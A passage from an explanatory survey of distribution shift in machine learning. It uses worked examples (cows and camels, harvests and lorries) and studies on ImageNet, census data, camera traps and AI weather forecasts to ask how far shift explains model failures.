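On this calculation, the changed mix lowers accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and the changed meaning lowers it by another 33.6. For the shape rule, the changed mix lowers accuracy from 90.0% to 65.8%, and the changed meaning raises it back to 90.0%. Its final accuracy is the same as at the start because the two changes, each of 24.2 points, cancel out.

How the drop in accuracy divides between the two changes depends on their order. If the meaning changes first, the background rule's accuracy falls from 95.0% to 78.8%, and then to 50.0% when the mix changes. In that order, the change in meaning accounts for only 16.2 points of the drop and the change in mix accounts for 28.8.

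In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) avoid choosing whether to change the mix or the meaning first by using a third, shared distribution of inputs. It weights each input in proportion to P(x)Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), which favours inputs that are common in both training and deployment. They move the mix from training to the shared distribution, change the meaning there, and then move the mix to deployment. In the cow and camel example, these three steps lower the accuracy from 95.0% to 91.3%, then to 69.4%, and then to 50.0%.

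| Method | Points lost to the changed mix | Points lost to the changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 11.4 | 33.6 |
| Change the meaning first | 28.8 | 16.2 |
| Use the shared distribution | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions would also meet their requirements, but they found the choice made little difference to their qualitative conclusions. The split is still useful because each part needs a different remedy. If deployment has more of the inputs that were difficult in training, developers can give those inputs more weight. If the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, they may have to collect new labels or find additional input variables. If the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, they need more examples of those inputs.

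### Dependence on the choice of variables

Whether the label's probability changes also depends on which variables count as the input. Given both cues, it changes in every row of the table. Given shape alone, it stays at 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 animals with a cow-like shape are cows in both training and deployment. Cow-like shapes also make up half of the photographs in both places, so there is no shift in the data if only shapes and labels are recorded. If only backgrounds and labels are recorded, the shift is a pure concept shift, because pastures still make up half of the photographs but the share of pasture photographs that show cows falls from 95% to 50%.

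If x is the whole photograph, the classifier's move can also be described as a covariate shift, provided the pixels of every picture are enough to determine which animal it shows. P(y | x) is then 0 or 1 for each picture and does not change when the classifier moves. In *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, Piratla (2022) makes the related point that models can fail under covariate shift because the relation between inputs and labels may be stable only for some features of the input, and a model that learns from limited data may come to depend on others.

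Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that a covariate shift can stop being one when information about the input is discarded. The halfway stage of the calculation above, with the new mix and the old meaning, is an example. With both cues, it is a covariate shift by construction. Without the shape cue, it is a concept shift, because the probability that an animal on a pasture is a cow falls from 95% before the shift to 83.6% after it. A label shift remains a label shift when information is discarded, because if the probability of each full input given the label stays the same, so does the probability of any part of it.

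A claim that a model failed because of covariate shift is therefore incomplete until it specifies the variables. This matters in practice because the standard remedy for covariate shift relies on P(y | x) staying the same for the variables in use.

### Importance weighting

That remedy is importance weighting, in which developers count each training example more or less heavily according to how common its input is in deployment. The method follows from the definition of risk. Under covariate shift, Q(y | x) = P(y | x), so the risk in deployment is

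R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) P(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

R_Q(f) = Σ P(x) P(y | x) [Q(x)/P(x)] ℓ(f(x), y) = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

The last expression is an average over the training distribution, so developers can estimate the risk in deployment from labelled training data if they know the weights w(x). Estimating the weights requires inputs from deployment but no labels. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls the derivation "a classic trick". *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira with formulating covariate shift in 2000.

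In the cow and camel example, a photograph whose cues agree gets a weight of 0.50/0.86 = 0.58, and one whose cues conflict gets 0.50/0.14 = 3.57. The weighted accuracy is 83.6% for the background rule and 65.8% for the shape rule. Weighting increases the background rule's lead from 5 points to nearly 18, even though that rule is 40 points less accurate than the shape rule in deployment. The weights correct the mix of inputs, but the labels still come from the old region, where the background was informative.

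Large weights make an estimate less precise even when the meaning has not changed. The 280 photographs with conflicting cues carry half of the total weight, and by a common rule of thumb the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 963 unweighted photographs. If the cues had conflicted in just 2 of the 2,000, each of those two would have a weight of 500, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on which animals they happened to show. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) lists large weights among the main causes of poor results. Shimodaira also proposed limiting the weights by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the estimate steadier but no longer corrects fully for the shift.

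For an input that never occurs in training, P(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. If a fifth of the photographs in deployment show beaches and none did in training, the weighted average covers only the other four fifths, however many training photographs there are. The same gap appears when both cues predict the label perfectly in training, because no training photograph then has conflicting cues.

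In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) distinguish four cases by comparing the set of inputs that can occur in training with the set that can occur in deployment. The sets may be identical, the training set may be wider, the deployment set may be wider, or they may overlap only in part. Ordinary importance weighting suits the first two cases, where every deployment input could also occur in training. In the other two, their method uses weighted training data for the deployment inputs that could occur in training and a small labelled sample from deployment for those that could not, such as photographs of beaches when training includes none.

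### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Developers who have no labels from deployment may still want to know how bad things could get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in deployment. It doesn't assume that P(y | x) stays the same. For every rule f in the set of candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

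R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½D + 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ

R_P(f) is the rule's error rate on the training distribution.

D measures how much the inputs differ between training and deployment, counting only differences that change how often two candidate rules disagree. Each pair of candidates has one disagreement rate in training and another in deployment, and D is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs. Since D depends only on the rules' answers, developers can estimate it without labels, for example by training another classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs.

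The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating D from m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and it shrinks towards zero as m grows. V is the VC dimension of the candidate set, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way.

λ is the smallest total of training error and deployment error that any single candidate achieves. It is small if at least one rule works well in both places.

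The proof compares f with the rule that achieves λ. In deployment, f can be wrong only where it disagrees with that rule or where that rule is also wrong. The rate at which the two disagree is at most ½D higher in deployment than in training, and in training it is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

In the cow and camel example, we take the candidates to be the shape rule, the background rule and their opposites, and assume unlimited unlabelled photographs. The shape and background rules disagree on 14% of photographs in training and 50% in deployment, so ½D is 0.36. The shape rule has an error of 0.10 in both places, so λ is 0.20.

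| Rule | Training error | ½D | λ | Upper limit | Actual error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Shape | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Both limits are correct, but the worse rule has the lower one. The training error is the only part of the bound that differs between candidates, so the limits always rank the candidates in the same order as the training error does. A developer can learn from the bound that the inputs have changed in a way that matters to some pair of rules, but not which candidate to trust.

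It also leaves λ unknown, because calculating λ requires labels from deployment. Ben-David and colleagues therefore concentrate on problems where there is reason to expect a small λ, such as filtering spam for a new user, since users mostly agree on what spam is.

Later researchers replaced λ with an explicit measure of how far P(y | x) changes. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure has no definite value when some inputs occur in only one of the two distributions. If the training data contains no beaches, there is no training probability of "cow" on a beach to compare with the probability in deployment. Their own measure pairs training inputs with nearby deployment inputs and compares the labels within each pair. Developers can estimate it from labelled samples of both distributions, but the result depends on how they define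 closeness, since two photographs with the same background may be close by one definition and far apart by another.

### Why generalisation needs limits on change

The bound compares two particular distributions. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, instead ask what anyone can guarantee from the training distribution alone, when deployment may bring any of a whole set of changes. They describe the world by a structural causal model, a list of equations that each produce one variable from its causes and some random noise. A change in the world is an intervention, which replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest alone. A good prediction function is one with a low worst-case risk:

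the largest value of E_i[(Y − f(X))²] over all interventions i in the set

Several causal models can produce the same training data but respond differently to interventions. A guarantee therefore requires that, however small a margin we choose, there is a single prediction function that comes within that margin of the lowest achievable worst-case risk in every model.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that without further restrictions no such function exists. Suppose a model that predicts electricity demand from temperature is trained only on days between 0 and 30 degrees, then used on days of 35 degrees. If we know only that demand varies continuously with temperature, the true curve could take any continuous path above 30 degrees. For any prediction function and any amount of error, some possible curve matches the training data perfectly but makes the function do worse than the optimum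 by at least that amount. More data from between 0 and 30 degrees would not help. The untasted bowls of oatmeal posed the same problem, but a wrong label there counted as only one mistake, while the error here has no upper limit.

Another of their results concerns hidden variables and holds even when all the equations are linear. Let ε be random noise that adds equally to X and Y, and let H = σε be a hidden variable. The training data are the same for every value of σ, because X and Y depend on ε but not on σ. Suppose an intervention then sets X to a multiple of H. The values of X now grow with σ, and so does the error of any rule that multiplies X by something other than its true causal effect on Y. Since σ can't be estimated from the training data, those data put no limit on this error.

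These worst-case results mean that the training data cannot rule out failure on the first hot day, not that the model will fail. A guarantee requires an assumption about the world, but a fairly modest one can be enough. If demand follows one straight line at all temperatures, data from the observed range determine it everywhere. If demand changes by at most K units per degree, two possible demand curves that agree at 30 degrees differ by at most 2Kδ at 30 + δ degrees. With K = 2 and δ = 5, a prediction that follows one such curve is at most 20 units from true demand at 35 degrees.

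Under the straight-line assumption, and with suitable interventions, a model can generalise to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, so the distance between distributions matters less than Ben-David and colleagues' bound might suggest.

### Causal assumptions

Causal assumptions also limit change by specifying which relations an intervention leaves intact. An intervention on any variables other than Y does not change the probability of Y given its direct causes. Researchers call this invariance or autonomy.

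Consider an example adapted from Christiansen and colleagues, with all quantities measured as departures from their averages. Rainfall R affects a harvest Y, and the harvest affects the number of lorries L that leave the farms:

Y = R + U

L = Y + V

U and V are independent noise with variances of 1 and 0.1. Predicting the harvest from rainfall gives a mean squared error of 1. Predicting it from the lorries gives 0.1, so a developer comparing test scores would choose the lorry rule. If a haulage company then adds s lorries regardless of the harvest, the lorry rule's error rises to 0.1 + s². With s = 2 it is 4.1, while the rainfall rule's error is still 1.

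The causal rule has the lower worst-case risk if s can be large. If s never exceeds 0.9, the lorry rule's error stays below 0.92, and the lorry rule remains the better choice. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that rules using more than the causes can do better against limited interventions, but may do worse than the causal rule if the interventions are stronger than expected. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model that used only causal variables was optimal for the worst case in theory, but a version that also used non-causal variables did even better on patients older than those in the training data.

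Nobody can infer such assumptions from the training data alone. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, stresses that causal conclusions from observational data always rest on some assumptions that those data cannot refute. The harvest data are equally consistent with the belief that lorries caused good harvests. Interventions also do not naturally represent every shift. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) lists selection bias and changes in the set of variables as exceptions.

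In the cow and camel example, the causes run from the label to the inputs, since the animal produces the outline and its owner decides where it stands. It is therefore useful to assume that the probability of each outline given the animal stays the same when the classifier is used in a new place. Under this assumption, the shape rule stays 90% accurate however the backgrounds change. But the probability of a cow given a cow-like outline stays the same only if cows and camels remain equally common. If cows fell to a tenth of the animals, the shape rule would still be right 90% of the time, but only half of the animals it labelled as cows would be cows.

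## How much measured failure distribution shift accounts for

In the cow and camel example, we could calculate the loss from a shift because we had invented both distributions. For a real model, someone has to collect and label a second set of cases and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Researchers have done this with photographs, census records, hospital patients and the weather.

### The second ImageNet test set

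ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and during the 2010s researchers measured progress in image recognition by scores on its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second test set with no shift from the original. They took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them, following the original instructions. The new set had 10,000 photographs, ten per category, and they ran dozens of existing classifiers on it.

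Every classifier was less accurate on the new photographs. The one that scored highest on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues equated the loss with about five years of progress in the field.

Chance could not explain a fall of this size, because 10,000 photographs give a margin of about 1 point. Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used to tune their models for almost a decade. If that were the cause, recent models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, the results followed the line

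new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so each extra point on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that costs every model the same amount, but they thought a difference between the two distributions more likely.

The workers' answers supported this. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and its selection frequency is the fraction of them who picked it as an example of its category. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool, all with correct labels:

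| Photographs in the test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A sample matching the original's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| A sample with frequencies of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of the later networks tested.

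The drop in accuracy on the matched sample is still puzzling, since the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points to a flaw in the matching. A small group of workers measures a photograph's selection frequency only roughly. Suppose half of all workers would pick a hard photograph and nine tenths would pick an easy one. Suppose also that 80% of newly downloaded photographs are hard, compared with 20% of those in ImageNet, which its makers had already filtered. Among photographs picked by exactly 7 of 10 workers, the true frequency then averages 0.54 for the new ones and 0.76 for the old ones, so matching the measured frequencies would fill the new test set with harder photographs. In that case, the collectors' attempt to prevent a distribution shift introduced one that lowered the scores.

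"Harder" here means harder for the classifiers. Recht and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. In an initial comparison, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old. Recht and colleagues suggested that object size, unusual poses and photographic filters might be responsible, but they did not establish which mattered.

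### Accuracy before and after a shift

Most shifts that occur in practice are less subtle than this. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of such real-world shifts, and its datasets include satellite images, camera-trap photographs and pictures of tissue. In a version of the satellite task described by Cai and colleagues, the training images date from before 2013, while the later test images date from 2016 onwards and cover a different mix of world regions. Models did significantly worse on the later images, and training methods designed for such shifts gave no meaningful improvement.

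Some of these datasets show the same straight line as the ImageNet results. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models before and after a range of shifts, including the satellite and camera-trap data from WILDS. The models that did better before a shift usually did better after it, whatever their architecture, training time or amount of training data. A developer can therefore usually choose the right model using the ordinary test, even though the test overstates how well that model will do after the shift.

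Recht and colleagues had sketched how such a line might arise, without claiming that theirs was the true explanation. Each model has a skill s, and each picture has a difficulty. The difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a model's chance of being right on a picture is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then its accuracy on the whole set is

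accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Let σ be 1, and suppose a shift raises the mean difficulty by 0.71. A model with 84% accuracy falls to 69%, and one with 50% falls to 31%. The better model loses 15 points rather than 19, and the ranking of the models stays the same. If we apply the inverse of Φ to each model's accuracy before and after the shift and plot one against the other, all the models lie on one straight line.

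This picture assumes that the same cases are difficult for every model, which isn't true of the rules in the cow and camel example. A clearly outlined cow in a desert is easy for the shape rule and impossible for the background rule. This is why choosing a rule by the ordinary test led to the wrong one for the new region.

Real data can also depart from the line. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for the tissue pictures in WILDS and for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative when training labels contain errors and the inputs contain nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. This may be because a model can fit a wrong label by using a nuisance feature, and then loses accuracy when that feature changes.

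*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where models' accuracies before and after a shift lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other tend to lie on a similar one. Developers can measure agreement without labels, so they can use unlabelled cases to estimate accuracy after a shift. But they need some reason to think that the line holds in their case, and a shift in Y given X can break it without changing the unlabelled inputs.

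### Dividing a drop in performance

P(x) and Q(x) are unknown in real data, so Cai and colleagues estimate errors on the shared distribution by training a second classifier to predict whether an input came from training or deployment. They weight each training case by the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case by the estimated probability that it came from training. In the cow and camel example, a training photograph gets a weight of 0.37 if its cues agree and 0.78 if they conflict. Both weighted samples then have the same mix of inputs, so any remaining difference in error comes from a change in Y given X.

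Cai and colleagues applied the method to models that use census records to predict whether a person has a job, and to the satellite images. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The standard errors are about 1 point or less.

| Change from training to deployment | More of the inputs that were already hard | Changed Y given X | Inputs rare or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
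| West Virginia to Maryland, without education data | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People aged up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged up to 25 to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Earlier to later satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Earlier to later satellite images, adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

Cai and colleagues created the shifts in the census cases themselves, so they could check the method against known answers. For the move to Maryland, they withheld education from the model's inputs. Education affects employment and is higher on average in Maryland. The method correctly attributed most of the drop in accuracy to a shift in Y given X. When they added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%, with no new training data from Maryland.

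The method was less reliable for choosing a remedy. When young people were merely over-represented, it attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare in training. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting more data in that case, but reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The satellite results show that a remedy can replace one shift with another. Domain-adversarial training trains a network to produce internal features that look alike for training and deployment images. It did so here, and the losses from changed inputs shrank. But the relation between those features and the labels now differed between the two periods, and the total drop hardly changed, at 7.0 points compared with 7.4. Both rows use the same images and labels, so whether Y given X had shifted depended on which features the network had learned.

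The method also compares only two distributions at a time, needs labels from deployment, and cannot be used if the distributions have no inputs in common.

### Y given X in tabular data

Three of these five comparisons were built to test the method, so they provide little evidence of which kind of shift is most common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied five tabular datasets, where each case is a row of recorded facts. They trained models in 86,000 configurations and found that shifts in Y given X were the most common. Namkoong's slides on this joint project, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, report that in 80% of 169 pairs of training and deployment data with a significant fall in performance, the fall was mainly due to shifts in Y given X.

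In one comparison, a model trained to predict income in California did badly in Puerto Rico. The researchers looked for groups whose recorded characteristics were related to income differently in the two places, and found them in occupations that depend on language. The model had no information about the languages people spoke, and adding it improved the predictions for Puerto Rico.

The 80% figure should not be applied to photographs. A row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income, so two people with identical rows can easily have different incomes if they live in different places. A photograph of a cow, by contrast, usually contains enough to identify the cow. The figure also depends on which columns the dataset includes.

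Still, the finding means that importance weighting and related methods are useful in fewer cases. It also limits the encouraging result known as accuracy on the line, because Namkoong reports that performance before and after the shift was correlated only where changes in the inputs dominated.

Training for a whole set of possible shifts did not solve the problem either. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Namkoong's group analysed 10,000 such models and found no dependable benefit. These worst-case distributions did not resemble data from the states where the models were used, and the choice of model type, such as decision trees, mattered more than the choice of distance.

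### Camera traps and biological images

All of these results date from before 2025, and the ImageNet classifiers are now very old. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that more data has not closed the gap in biology. Their article is an opinion piece based on earlier studies and includes no new experiment.

In a 2020 study, a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 projects across the United States was about 97% accurate on images like those in its training data. On other datasets from the same region, its accuracy fell to as little as 36%, though that was the worst result and not a typical one. The network's training images were far more varied than those of Beery and colleagues, who used only twenty cameras, so a lack of variety may not fully explain their results.

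O'Shea-Wheller and Murray attribute the gap to the many ways pictures of an animal can differ. Distance, angle, background and the other species present combine into more possibilities than any test set can cover. They conclude that the only true way to evaluate a model for a given use is to test it on data from that use. In the meantime, they want authors to publish their test images, state the conditions under which a score should hold, and link to tools that let users try a model on their own pictures.

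The advice is sound even if the argument for it is too general. Every collection of pictures, including those on which models do well, leaves out most possible combinations, so the number of combinations cannot explain why accuracy was 36% on one dataset and higher on others.

### Weather beyond the historical record

In weather forecasting, researchers can compare AI models with HRES, a model based on physical equations and run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and they match or beat HRES on many standard measures.

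Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested these models on weather outside the range of the training data. For each calendar month at every land grid point outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then identified when the weather in 2018 and 2020 broke these records. In 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these came from neighbouring locations in the same event, which were counted separately.

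Over all of 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, and all of them forecast wind better. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the interval between a forecast and the weather it describes). The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme values in training, which physical equations do not have.

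*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) disputes this inference, pointing out that the AI models in the study learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Even the best possible forecast of this kind will be too mild, on average, on days selected because they turned out to be extreme. Suppose that 90% of the variance in temperature is predictable, that the rest is chance, and that both parts follow bell curves. On days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, the best possible forecasts average 9 degrees above normal. On days that turn out 15 degrees above, they average 13.5. The shortfall grows from 1 degree to 1.5, as it would under a soft cap, even though these forecasts have no cap.

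By itself, this doesn't explain why HRES did better. In the same example, a single physical simulation that captured the predictable 90% and drew the rest at random would also fall short by 1 degree and 1.5 degrees on average. The choice of reference data may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own estimate of current conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored all the models against the same data. On the heat and cold records identified by ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors when ERA5 was the reference, and HRES had smaller errors when its own data was the reference. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference.

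Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated both objections. They also selected cases where the forecasts, instead of the observations, exceeded the record, and they tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES's data. HRES did better each time. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that after all the models' forecasts are recalibrated in the same way, the AI models usually have more potential to predict extremes accurately. That would mean their forecasts often indicate that something exceptional is coming but understate its size.

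Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together express the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them against the European Centre's physical ensemble on 2022 weather, using a score that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. Three of the four also did better on wind.

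For heat far beyond the old record (by more than two standard deviations of the yearly highs), the advantage grew to between 55% and 62%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the data contained only 28 such cases, and three of the four AI systems scored worse on them than the physical ensemble. Their advantage came from giving fewer false alarms. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) supports the AI ensembles more directly. It finds that record heat exceeded every forecast in the physical ensemble much more often than it exceeded every forecast in the AI ensembles.

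Physics-based models can understate extremes too. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* finds that both kinds of model tended to make the storms that hit Britain in February 2020 too weak, particularly more than five to seven days ahead. The case that training data limits learned models is strongest for wind, but even there Van Velthoven and colleagues do not think the cause has been isolated.

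### Economic theories and black boxes

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) similarly compares two economic theories of how people value risky options, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, with black-box algorithms. The algorithms usually predicted better when the training and test cases came from the same domain, but the theories usually predicted better when the domains differed.

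The suggested reason is that the black boxes had not found the structure the domains share. This resembles what Zhang and colleagues say about physical equations, and it fits Christiansen and colleagues' result that generalisation requires an assumption about what stays the same. A theory supplies such an assumption in advance. The comparison doesn't show that theories always transfer better, since a theory that assumed the wrong structure would make the same error in every domain.

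### Distance and data from the target

If distribution shift causes these failures, larger shifts should generally cause larger drops in performance. The employment models fit this pattern. The model trained only on people up to 25 lost about 17 points on the general population, while the one trained on a sample with too many young people lost about 7.

But it is often unclear what counts as a large shift. In 2024, GraphCast accurately forecast rainfall in Dubai that was unprecedented in the city's records. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* considers whether a model can predict an event new to one region because similar events have occurred in others. The rain was far outside the training data for Dubai, but it may not have been far outside the training data for the world as a whole. Conversely, the two ImageNet test sets looked almost identical to the people who made them,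 yet accuracy on them differed by more than 10 points.

The account also predicts that data from the place of use should help, and it usually does. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* tested models that screen hospital patients for COVID-19. A model from elsewhere, adapted using half of the new hospital's training data, did about as well as a model built for that hospital using all of it. But a hospital must have seen some cases before it can adapt a model.

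Developers who lack such data may also struggle to know which predictions to trust, because methods for judging reliability do not always transfer to new settings. *Prediction transfer does not imply reliability transfer in single-cell foundation models* tests estimators trained in one biological setting to predict when a model of cells is reliable. Their success in another setting varied widely and depended heavily on the setting they were trained in.

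Improvement after retraining is also weak evidence about what went wrong. Retraining on data from a new hospital would help whether its patients were older, its doctors recorded symptoms differently, or the original model had relied on a quirk of the first hospital's records. For California and Puerto Rico, the calculations identified the occupations in which the relationship between income and the recorded facts differed, but someone who knew that the two places have different official languages had to suggest the missing variable.

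## Whether distribution shift explains failure or only restates it

The comparisons of photographs, census records and forecasts all started with two sets of collected cases. We can also have a general reason to suspect a shift before anyone compares the data. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that a deployed system presumably did no harm in training, because otherwise nobody would have deployed it. If it does harm in deployment, the likely reason is some difference between the two environments.

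Plaut calls this a simplified argument and lists exceptions to it. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Developers do not deploy a system that they have seen do harm in training.
2. If a system does harm in training, its developers see it.
3. If a system does no harm in training but does harm in deployment, the likely cause is a difference between the two.

The first two premises together imply that a deployed system did no harm in training, which here includes tests on cases from the same source as the training data. Under the third, any later harm is due to a shift.

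### Faults that were already there

The first premise is plausible for glaring faults. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a similar but narrower claim, that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed to the extent that their capabilities also fail. But developers also release systems with known faults. A program that misses 2% of tumours in testing may still be worth using, and if it then misses 2% in a hospital, there is no reason to look for a distribution shift.

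The second premise depends on how good the testing is. Suppose 100 systems have a fault that appears on familiar cases, and 30 others have a fault that appears only on new ones. If testing catches 90 of the 100, then 40 faulty systems reach the public, and shift is responsible for 30 of them, or 75%. If testing catches only 50, shift is responsible for 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

Testing can miss a fault because nobody looks for it, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, or because the fault is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, and the queries in testing and deployment come from the same distribution. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but a billion queries in deployment will produce about 1,000. Even a perfect score on the test only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below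 about 3 in 10,000.

Developers can sometimes forecast such failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given bad behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. By extending this trend, they could predict the emergence of such behaviours at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

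Ordinary training also causes some language model errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a model three times for a researcher's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates. The paper argues that training objectives would produce errors like this even if the training data contained no errors.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) estimates how often this happens with arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training statements each give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data. Then roughly a fifth of further statements from the same source would give birthdays absent from the training data. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match these frequencies, must assign about a fifth of its probability to such birthdays. The training data doesn't show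 which of them are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

This explanation predicts where errors should occur, since it gives no reason to expect them in arithmetic or in facts that appear more than once in the training data. Language models also invent references to books and articles, though many real ones appear in the data repeatedly, so those errors need another explanation. Plaut includes hallucination among the failures that distribution shift can at least sometimes explain, but no shift is needed to explain errors about birthdays that appear only once.

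### When a test score can vouch for a model

Better testing would make the second premise more reliable, but in some settings no test on the available data is good enough. *No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) distinguishes active from passive data collection. In active collection, researchers choose which cases to sample, so they can make the test set representative of the cases they care about. In passive collection, they take whatever a social system produces. For example, a film service may want to know how every user would rate every film, but it has ratings only for films that its users chose to watch, often because the service recommended them.

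Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, with most of the ratings missing. Nickel defines a possible world as a complete table that agrees with the known ratings and with whatever we assume about people's tastes. A setting is test-valid if, for at least one model,

P(|θ − L| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the error estimated from the test, L is the model's risk over the whole table, and ε and δ are small margins. The probability is over possible worlds because we cannot tell from the data which one is real.

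The rank of the table measures the complexity of people's tastes. In a table of rank k, k numbers describe each user and another k describe each film. To get a rating, we multiply each of the user's numbers by the corresponding number for the film and add the results. Suppose k is 2, ratings run from 1 to 5, and films A, B and C have the numbers (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). If a user has rated only film A, with a 4, the user's first number is 4, but the second could be anything from 1 to 5. The rating for film C could therefore be anything from 2.5 to 4.5. If the user also rated film B, the two ratings would determine the rating for C.

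In practice, the films' numbers also have to be worked out from ratings. Every user and film must therefore belong to a k-core, a group in which each user has rated at least k of the group's films and each film has ratings from at least k of the group's users. Nickel proves that if some users or films are outside the k-core, the setting is not test-valid for the table as a whole. The proof assumes that all possible worlds of rank k or less are equally likely. The result applies to every way of estimating the error from the same ratings, including importance weighting and causal methods.

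A test score can still be evidence that a model works on the kinds of cases the system produces by itself, such as films that people choose to watch, if those cases fall within a large enough core. But in social systems a few people usually supply a lot of data and most supply little. In numbers modelled on Book-Crossing, a collection of book ratings, all users have enough ratings if the rank is 8, but only 11.3% do if it is 20, and 0.2% if it is 100.

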